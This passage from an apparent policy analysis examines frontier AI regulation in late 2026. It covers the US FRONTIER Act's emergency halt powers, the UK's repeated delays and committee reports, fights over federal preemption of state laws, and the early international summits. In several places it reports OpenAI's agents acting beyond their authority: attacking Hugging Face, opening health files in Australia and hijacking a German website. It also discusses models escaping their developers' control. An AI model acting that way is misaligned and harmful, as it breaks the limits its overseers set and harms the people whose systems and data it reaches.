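Critics of halt powers fear that politicians would use them against companies they dislike, and the June order gave these critics some evidence. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had begun when the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports that some observers, including Dean Ball, wondered whether the order was part of that dispute. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

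This argument is strong against vague powers, which the US government already has. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, a hearing and a report to Congress within three days of each order. It would also be the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though they could still use export controls for another stated reason, such as espionage. The Act's 45 days without ordinary court review are hard to justify. Letting a judge review a provisional order within a few days, while the halt remained in place, would protect the company without adding much danger.

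The objection about rivals is more persuasive against a general pause than against an order aimed at one model. If every American developer stopped for a year, a Chinese company might catch up. Landes notes that a pause without an international agreement could give up the American lead without reducing the underlying risk. But letting a model keep running after it has escaped its developer's control does not help the United States compete. A halt of several months could still be very expensive, and executives might hide problems to avoid one. Shorter halts and lighter penalties for companies that report promptly would reduce that temptation.

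Open-weight models are the clearest limit on these powers. Once a developer publishes the weights, thousands of people in many countries can store copies, and no order to the developer can recall them. SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them, but not an unconnected person who had already downloaded the model.

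Officials would therefore have to act before the weights are released. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights could count as a "substantial modification", which would require the developer to publish a new risk report no later than the release. That would give officials very little time to issue an order. A compulsory notice period of perhaps 30 days would give them longer, and would delay an irreversible step by only a month.

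## Why the UK has no frontier AI law

British ministers could have taken any of the powers that American lawmakers are now debating, because all three governments since 2023 have had majorities in the Commons. None has introduced a frontier AI bill. Rishi Sunak's government argued that it was too early to legislate. Keir Starmer's government, elected in July 2024, promised legislation but kept postponing it. Andy Burnham's government, in office since July 2026, says it will legislate if necessary but has concentrated on an international agreement. A dispute over copyright, hopes of American investment and relations with President Trump seem to have contributed to the delay.

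### Sunak's case for waiting

In March 2023 ministers published the white paper they had promised in 2021. They left AI to existing regulators, as they had in July 2022, and cut the six principles to five, which are listed in *Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Regulators would at first have no legal duty to apply the principles. Ministers justified this as flexible, agile and good for innovation, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. They expected to pass a law later requiring regulators to take the principles into account, but never did.

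The regulators had limited money and powers. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 had some responsibility for AI by February 2026. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair called equivalent to a 35% cut. The commission, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom could not refuse a new AI product or approve one in advance. More money would help them deal with biased hiring software, but not with a model that is still being trained.

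In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak said he would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. AISI would study the technology first. In February 2024 his ministers accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on AI. They said they would consider binding rules for the most capable models if existing protections proved inadequate and they lost confidence in companies' voluntary measures.

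Parliament wasn't pressing the government to move faster. In February 2024, a Lords committee complained that policy had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety" and should do more to promote the technology's opportunities (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). In May, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said the sector-by-sector approach was right (*We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*), but they wanted the next government to report every quarter on whether its conditions for legislating had been met (Gilbert + Tobin, *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*).

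Sunak's argument was good in 2023, when officials had almost no evidence of their own, and AISI has since supplied a great deal. But waiting for more evidence only works as a policy if someone eventually decides there is enough. Sunak's ministers had not yet decided that when he lost the July 2024 election.

### Labour's promise and the delays of 2025

Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation. In the King's Speech in July 2024, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, and its list of planned bills did not include one on AI. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a law would follow within a year, making the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and giving AISI more independence from ministers.

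The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas but had put it off until at least the summer. Its Labour sources said the government wanted to stay aligned with the new Trump administration, and ministers reportedly feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a longer delay and said Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill in the next session of Parliament, covering copyright as well as safety.

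Copyright was one of the most bitterly contested subjects he could have added. In December 2024 the government had proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers objected, and in the spring of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended an unrelated data bill to protect them. A comprehensive bill might have settled both questions, but it meant that a measure aimed at a handful of developers had to wait for the technology and creative industries to reach an agreement.

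Economic growth gave ministers another reason for caution. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in the UK, and the two governments signed a technology agreement. When MPs debated AI safety that December, Kanishka Narayan, then minister for AI opportunities, said on the government's behalf that the country's prosperity "will be led by science, technology and AI", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025). The same month, the United States suspended the agreement over wider trade disputes. Holding back an AI law had evidently not been enough to protect the agreement, though relations between the two countries might have been worse if the UK had passed one.

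The session in which Kyle had planned to introduce his bill began in 2026 with another King's Speech, but there was still no frontier AI bill. Copyright also remained unsettled, and in a Lords debate on 4 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer complained that ministers kept kicking it "down the road". He also quoted the view of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, that the government's approach is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

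Parliament has given ministers one relevant power. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). They had not used the power by mid-October. It looks like a poor basis for rules on loss of control, since a model can escape its developer's control without producing any illegal content.

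### Burnham's change of mind

Burnham took office with other priorities. AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). But on 20 July he gave Narayan a seat in Cabinet as AI minister. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham has since admitted he "had to be persuaded" to do so and is "extremely relieved" that he did.

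The disclosures about OpenAI's agents then led to calls for a law. On 16 September Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the government's position. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he was examining how "existing institutions and regulatory framework need to respond". He said the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration, but committed to none.

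He was blunter at Labour's party conference that autumn. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

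Lawyers disagreed with the minister's account of the law, and John Buyers of the firm CMS told Breese that he was overstating it. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in the UK risks a civil lawsuit, but has probably not committed a crime and can avoid the problem by buying licences. The nearest test in court was Getty Images' case against Stability AI, but Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK.

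That case shows that copyright does little for safety, since a developer can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain. Ministers had also tried to relax the restriction that Narayan was now relying on. Even a complete ban on building frontier models in Britain would not affect the American models that British banks and hospitals already use.

Narayan's tone changed on 12 October, when he promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary", though he announced no bill. He argued that laws alone achieve little, and gave the example of early factory legislation, which protected few children until Parliament created inspectors in 1833. The example is fair, but it supports his critics at least as well, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI has the experts but no comparable right.

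Narayan also argued that one country cannot solve the problem alone, because openly distributed models cross borders. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the speech also came with plans to identify serious AI incidents and near misses. She adds that two pilot schemes had already used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems.

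### The human rights committee's report

Two parliamentary committees had meanwhile concluded that the existing laws were inadequate. The first, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reported on 14 September after an inquiry of more than a year. Its chair, Alex Sobel, had introduced his own superintelligence bill six days earlier.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mostly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. But the problem it identifies also applies to loss of control. British law deals with AI mainly after someone deploys it, and so puts more responsibility on users than on designers. The committee notes in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that no regulator can test a model before release or block it.

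The committee wants an AI Act covering every sector, with heavier duties for riskier systems, and a single regulator to enforce it. Its proposed bans include developing very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Ministers would settle the details after a public consultation.

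Some regulators were less convinced. The data protection regulator told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Regulators who gave evidence in February preferred a coordinating body to a single new regulator. Similarly, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that one regulator could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services, and they warn that an Act would take time to draft.

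The government's reply was due by 14 November. Sobel has complained that ministers have no sense of urgency and that waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving industry means noticing the risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

### Guardrails for growth

Byrne's committee looked more directly at frontier developers. It began its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and government officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

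The former employees told MPs that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and the prospect of losing money discouraged staff from speaking out. The companies said they would not release unsafe models. But according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the hearings showed that each company used its own safety thresholds and judged for itself whether it had met them. Outside evaluators had no guaranteed access.

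The committee agreed its report on 10 November, four weeks after that hearing, and published it on 18 November. This was quick for a select committee. Former employees who resigned in protest are not a representative sample of staff, but the main findings don't depend on their evidence, because anyone can check what British law requires.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps:

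| Gap | Position in the UK today | What the committee wants |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Developers set their own thresholds | Ministers decide, using AISI's evidence |
| Access to models | AISI negotiates it | A statutory power |
| Independent verification | Optional | A regulator can require it |
| Training, testing and internal use | No specific rules | Enforceable safeguards during development |
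| Safety evidence before release | The developer decides what is enough | Compulsory assessments with outside scrutiny |
| Incident reporting | No duty specific to frontier AI | Compulsory reports, including near misses |
| Power to stop | Untested emergency powers | A regulator can pause training, block a release or suspend a service |
| Release that nobody can reverse | No specific rules | Stronger safeguards |
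| Liability and redress | Negligence and consumer law | Clear responsibility along the supply chain |
| Whistleblowers | General employment law | Protected ways to report concerns |

To close the gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, alongside duties to prevent harm, protections for people's digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the rules. Companies may show AISI less if the same people can punish them for what they find, so the separation is an advantage over earlier proposals for a single body. But the two bodies would compete for the same scarce technical experts. The regulator would also have a narrower job than the one the human rights committee wants, so the objection that it could not understand every sector is weaker.

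Byrne's committee presents all this as good for the economy. Using OECD estimates, it calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that businesses will adopt AI faster if they trust it. Narayan had already accepted that premise, telling MPs that Britain would benefit only if people "adopt it with trust", according to UK Parliament. But the £400 billion is not an estimate of what regulation would add. People adopted smartphones and social media quickly without a safety regulator, so the committee's case is stronger on safety than on growth.

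Even if ministers accepted the proposal now, it would not become law until 2028, after Burnham's G20 summit, assuming the next session opens in mid-2027 and the bill takes about a year.

### What the government has offered instead

Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The new committee puts the prime minister in charge of arguments that had involved several departments, including the one responsible for growth, but it doesn't create any power over companies.

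*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists other domestic measures, mostly on cybersecurity. Burnham ordered an investigation of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a review of every department's defences. A National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December. The office says the Budget includes £500 million in new money for this work and for testing frontier AI. Two days later Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disabled their first.

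One reason for the emphasis on defence is a rise in reported AI-assisted attacks. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre received more such reports in November than in the previous six months combined. But better defences still leave developers free to decide how carefully they train and test their models.

Byrne pointed out at the hearing that Burnham's four principles resembled his own committee's, and asked whether the companies would accept them. The prime minister replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He called the principles the start of "a conversation about global guardrails". His statement that day did not commit him to putting them into British law.

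The committee supports an international agreement but had warned that pursuing one must not delay safeguards at home. It asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months (by 18 February 2027). They have until about 18 January 2027 to reply to the full report.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers do intend to pass one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which they introduced in November 2025 and which had reached the Lords by October 2026. It would tighten the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and to companies that run other organisations' IT. All of these would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

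The bill's duties fall on organisations that run important computer systems and concern how well they protect them. If an American company's AI agent broke into a British water company, the water company would have to report the attack and could be fined if its defences were poor. The developer would have no duty to report merely because it had built the agent. If the agent escaped from a test in California and never reached a British organisation covered by the bill, nobody would have to report the escape to the UK.

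The rules for data centres come closer to AI development, because companies train models there. But operators would only have to keep their buildings and servers secure. They wouldn't have to find out what their customers were training. The bill as introduced also lets ministers give orders to the organisations it covers when a threat to their systems endangers national security. A minister might try to use that power to make a data centre operator disconnect a dangerous model. This would be unusual, because the power was designed for cyberattacks, and it would work only if the model was running in the UK.

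The bill does not cover the attack that Burnham was responding to, because its main rules do not apply to government departments. Ministers plan an amendment that would commit them to reviewing whether to include government services.

### Would a British law make much difference?

Ministers' most defensible reason for not legislating is that most leading developers are abroad. Byrne's committee accepts that firms based in the United States and China make most of the most advanced models, beyond the UK's reach. A British law could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. It might also lead companies to delay releasing models in Britain or to withhold them, as Meta withheld a model from the European Union in 2024 because of uncertainty about the rules. Companies could also become less willing to help AISI.

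However, countries often regulate foreign companies that want to sell to their residents. The UK already does this for medicines, personal data and, through the Online Safety Act 2023, social media. Enforcement can be hard, as when the American message board 4chan refused to pay an Ofcom fine in 2025 and sued the regulator in the United States. Frontier developers are easier to reach because they have British offices and large British customers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, although the leading American developers are mostly based in California.

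A UK law could make safety reports, outside testing and incident reporting conditions of selling a model in Britain. A company might also accept limits on its training and internal research to keep its British customers, but officials would struggle to check what it did abroad. The law would therefore be weakest against recursive self-improvement, the danger that worries Burnham most.

The argument therefore casts doubt on whether a British law would prevent loss of control, but it is a poor reason to have no law. Earlier information would help ministers prepare, and Burnham would find it easier to ask other countries to require developers to report incidents if Britain already did.

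Ministers could start with a short bill requiring developers that sell frontier models in Britain to send officials the frameworks, incident reports and summaries of internal risks that they already prepare for California. The summaries would need the same protection from public disclosure as in California. Companies would have little extra to write, so they and the US government would struggle to call the duty a serious burden.

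## Why the US has state laws but no federal one

British ministers have had the votes to pass a frontier AI law but have not introduced one. In the US, lawmakers have introduced many bills, but Congress has passed none, while California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law. Much of the argument in Washington has been about whether Congress should override those state laws. President Trump and many large technology companies want a single national rule. Most Democrats and some Republicans will not give up state laws in return for a weak federal one. Neither side has had enough votes to win, and the midterm elections of November 2026 changed the balance without ending the deadlock.

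### How preemption works

When Congress preempts state law, it can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. Congress can also set a ceiling, which stops states from going further. Since 1978, for example, federal law has barred states from regulating airline fares, even though the federal government was giving up control of fares too.

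Most proposals for a federal AI law have been for ceilings, which would stop states from setting stricter rules. A ceiling helps companies because they can plan around one rule for the whole country and lobby one legislature. This preemption of state law is also the most valuable thing Congress can offer the industry, so supporters of safety rules can ask for audits and incident reports in exchange. Every new state law makes that deal harder to reach. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption."

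### The change of aims under Trump

President Biden's 2023 order treated safety as a condition for benefiting from AI. In October 2024, his national security memorandum made CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, the main contact for companies whose models needed government testing. Three days after taking office, Trump signed an order that set a different goal, "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and told his advisers to write a plan to achieve it.

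The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of it concerns faster innovation, more data centres and power stations, and exports to allies. But it also acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to improve interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), find ways to control AI systems, and make them harder to trick.

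This is a fair description of a technical problem that also worries safety researchers. But the plan gives a narrower reason for solving it, which is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It proposes research and government testing, but no duty on companies to understand a model before using it. The plan also recommends steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones, but it doesn't define either word.

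### The moratorium of 2025

The first attempt to block state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected. Senate procedure for budget bills excludes measures that have little to do with spending, so Senator Ted Cruz made the ban a condition for states to receive broadband money. A deal to shorten the ban to five years then failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

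The margin overstates how many senators supported state regulation. Cruz himself voted to remove the freeze once it was clear that he had lost. But the vote showed that a freeze with no federal rules to replace the state laws could not pass, and Republican leaders failed again that autumn when they tried to add one to the annual defence bill. If the House version had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed three months after the vote.

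### The order of December 2025

Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge these laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws and to deny states that had them some of the money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Sacks promised to spare child safety laws. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, replied that "an executive order can't block states".

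As DeSantis said, an executive order cannot override state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and federal funding. To win in court, the Justice Department has to show that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. There is no federal statute on frontier AI. The constitutional argument is that one state's rules burden commerce in all the others, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

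The task force began work in January 2026. Four months later, the Commerce Department's list had still not appeared, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In the best-known case, xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems. Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration can count that as a success, though Colorado's legislators had been trying to soften the law long before the suits.

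In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's gives way wherever it conflicts with "a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law. No court had ruled on the FTC's proposed position by the end of November.

Political pressure has worked better than litigation. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill with public safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and a right for whistleblowers to sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).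 Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. A primary result has many causes, but backing the bill evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made the first serious attempt at a bargain on 4 June, when they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI models, but could still regulate how people use them. In return, developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish safety frameworks and admit licensed auditors every six months.

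Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists the other terms, including $300 million for CAISI over three years, about ten times its regular budget, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audit rules and the freeze would expire together, so neither side could keep the one it wanted without renewing the other.

Two software trade associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, opposed it. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a report carried by ArcaMax that the draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling". The leaders of the House Democrats'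 commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft, partly because a single bill would have needed to clear as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the science committee passed eleven bills carrying most of the package in July, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, so that bill is a rewritten part of the Great American AI Act rather than a rival to it. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

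The rewrite changed the bill's terms considerably. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" for developers covering transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Obernolte and Trahan also added the emergency orders that would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model, and left out the draft's section on whistleblowers. Public Knowledge, one of the consumer groups that had opposed the draft, now supports the bill.

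| | Great American AI Act, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan's outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would block | Laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models | Transparency, audit and incident rules for developers on catastrophic risk | Only laws weaker than the federal rule |
| What states could still do | Regulate use, and apply general laws | The same, with explicit protection for child safety and state purchasing rules | Also set stricter safety rules for developers |
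| Audits | Every six months for large developers | Yearly for large developers, plus a safety assessment at least every six months for the very largest | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement |
| Sponsors | Obernolte and Trahan | Obernolte and Trahan | Trahan alone so far |

The July version covers fewer subjects, but the official summary gives no end date for the ban. A state might argue that the word "new" protects laws already in force, although the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

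The section on auditors contains another, less noticed override. Under the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), nobody could sue a licensed auditor under federal or state law over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the work without some protection, but this provision would also shield careless auditors from such lawsuits.

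On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make the bill's requirements a minimum for state laws instead of a maximum. If the final text keeps the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, that deadline would replace California's usual 15 days. It would be much harder to decide whether a state law with a wider definition of an incident but a slower deadline was "more protective". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

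### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC inquiry

While Congress argued, the administration began to review what it could do under existing law. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due by 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, Sacks is an outside participant, and the group is to consult consumers, religious organisations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies.

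The Force's charter, summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, includes a review of how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government. That review could expose the same gaps as the July attack on Hugging Face. But the Force is unlikely to recommend a new law. Its charter calls for improvements "under existing authorities", officials said it would leave the industry mainly responsible for managing risk, and Clayton has stressed that "the risk of not being first is high".

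Andrew Ferguson, one of the Force's vice chairs, also heads the FTC. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The commission is looking for unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives. It could therefore obtain internal records about this year's incidents that no state official has seen. Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, so he seems unlikely to use the findings to argue for a licensing system. Even as it investigates AI companies, his commission is proposing that some of the state laws they dislike are invalid.

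### Lobbying and election money

Companies on both sides have spent heavily, though not equally. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying across all subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours one national rule, said it had raised $125 million that year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In early 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to spend another $65 million on state elections.

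In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Carson helps to lead the group, so his criticism of the draft, like much of the praise for it, comes from someone with industry funding. These are early sums, not campaign totals, but they suggest that opponents of state regulation started with several times as much money.

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that voters in key races turned down industry-backed candidates despite the money spent to support them. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House.

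### What the midterms did and didn't show

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress.

The question combined AI with data centres, and the local campaigns were about data centres, so the result should not be read as a vote about loss of control. Those campaigns included 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres, of which voters approved 40. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called data centres a major factor, but that the economy and the cost of living ranked higher.

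An August survey of 1,000 adults found that 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Asked to explain why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a general distrust of AI or its makers and 10% the cost of electricity and water, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. General distrust of AI covers far more than fear of losing control of it.

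Hendrix cites stronger evidence of support for regulation. In a survey earlier in 2026 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The Republican figure matters more if Congress has to override a veto.

### What the new Congress could pass

With 56 senators, the Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of those voting in each house. If every member votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

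Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" in September and said that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. The FRONTIER Act would give him another reason to object, because it would restrict his freedom to limit a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto should push Democrats towards light rules aimed at the main concerns. One would expect this conclusion from the Cato Institute, but it is probably right about which bills could become law.

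The federal bills most likely to pass are narrow and already have Republican sponsors. One would establish CAISI in law, and another, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require testing by the Energy Department. Hawley says his bill would add "a little more process" to what the administration does informally, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, thinks Congress could also move quickly on disclosure and outside audits, because both the big developers and safety advocates support them. Congress could attach any of these measures to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill.

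Whether Congress passes a bigger law again depends on preemption. A federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, would please Democrats such as Maria Cantwell, who opposes overriding the states if the federal standard is too weak. But it would remove the main reason for companies and Republicans to support the bill. A ceiling, which would block stricter state rules, would attract companies and Republicans but put off those Democrats. Trahan's change therefore makes the FRONTIER Act more likely to pass the House but less likely to survive a veto, unless a serious incident changes Republican minds.

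Democrats will be able to investigate without Trump's signature. From January they will control the committees, which can demand documents and question executives under oath about incidents that only the companies have described. About two dozen members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess what went wrong when an AI system fails and advise Congress on how to respond. Investigations can't require a company to change anything, but they may produce the evidence for a later law.

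### One national rule or state experiments?

Supporters of a single federal rule point to the number of state AI bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It estimates that preempting state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035. As Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

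The patchwork of state laws is a real problem for a company that sells hiring software in every state. It is much less of a problem for frontier safety, because only three states have frontier safety laws and those laws share most of their text. A developer that has written a framework for California has already done most of the work needed to comply in New York.

There are better arguments for national rules. A model that escapes its developer would not be confined to one state. Only the federal government has classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, can negotiate with China, and could plausibly pay for enough experts. A federal law would also cover a laboratory that moved to a state with no rules. These are reasons for Congress to act, but none of them requires it to stop the states from doing more.

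The case for state experiments has limits too. In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis praised states for trying new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". That does not hold for a catastrophe, because a state whose rules failed could not contain the damage. But the states are testing disclosure, reporting and audits, where mistakes do little harm and lawmakers can learn from them. The Hugging Face attack showed within seven months that California's definition of an incident was too narrow, and a federal bill need not repeat the mistake. Congress may learn something similar about audits from Illinois in 2028.

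A floor seems the better choice while nobody knows which rules work. A ceiling would be easier to defend if the federal rules were at least as strict as the best state law and the ban expired unless Congress renewed it. Duplicated paperwork, the companies' most reasonable complaint, has a simpler remedy than a ceiling. SB 53 already lets California accept an incident report made under an equivalent federal rule, and other states could do the same once one exists.

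## International agreements and the rules of other governments

Even a strict American law would not bind developers in other countries. If a government slows its own companies, a rival country may overtake it, and an AI system that escapes control may not stay in the country where it was built. In 2026, OpenAI's agents opened health files in Australia and hijacked a website in Germany. As of December 2026, no international agreement requires any country to limit frontier AI. The strictest rules in force are the European Union's, which also apply to foreign companies that sell models there.

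Governments face the same prisoner's dilemma as the companies, but only while the danger is uncertain and the rewards of leading look large. A government that expected to lose control of its own model would have reason to slow down even if others did not. Where the dilemma does hold, an agreement could help both sides, provided each could tell whether the other was complying.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

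Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. None of the main texts is legally binding.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | What it said about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the UK, the US and China | Warned of "unintended issues of control" and possible catastrophic harm |
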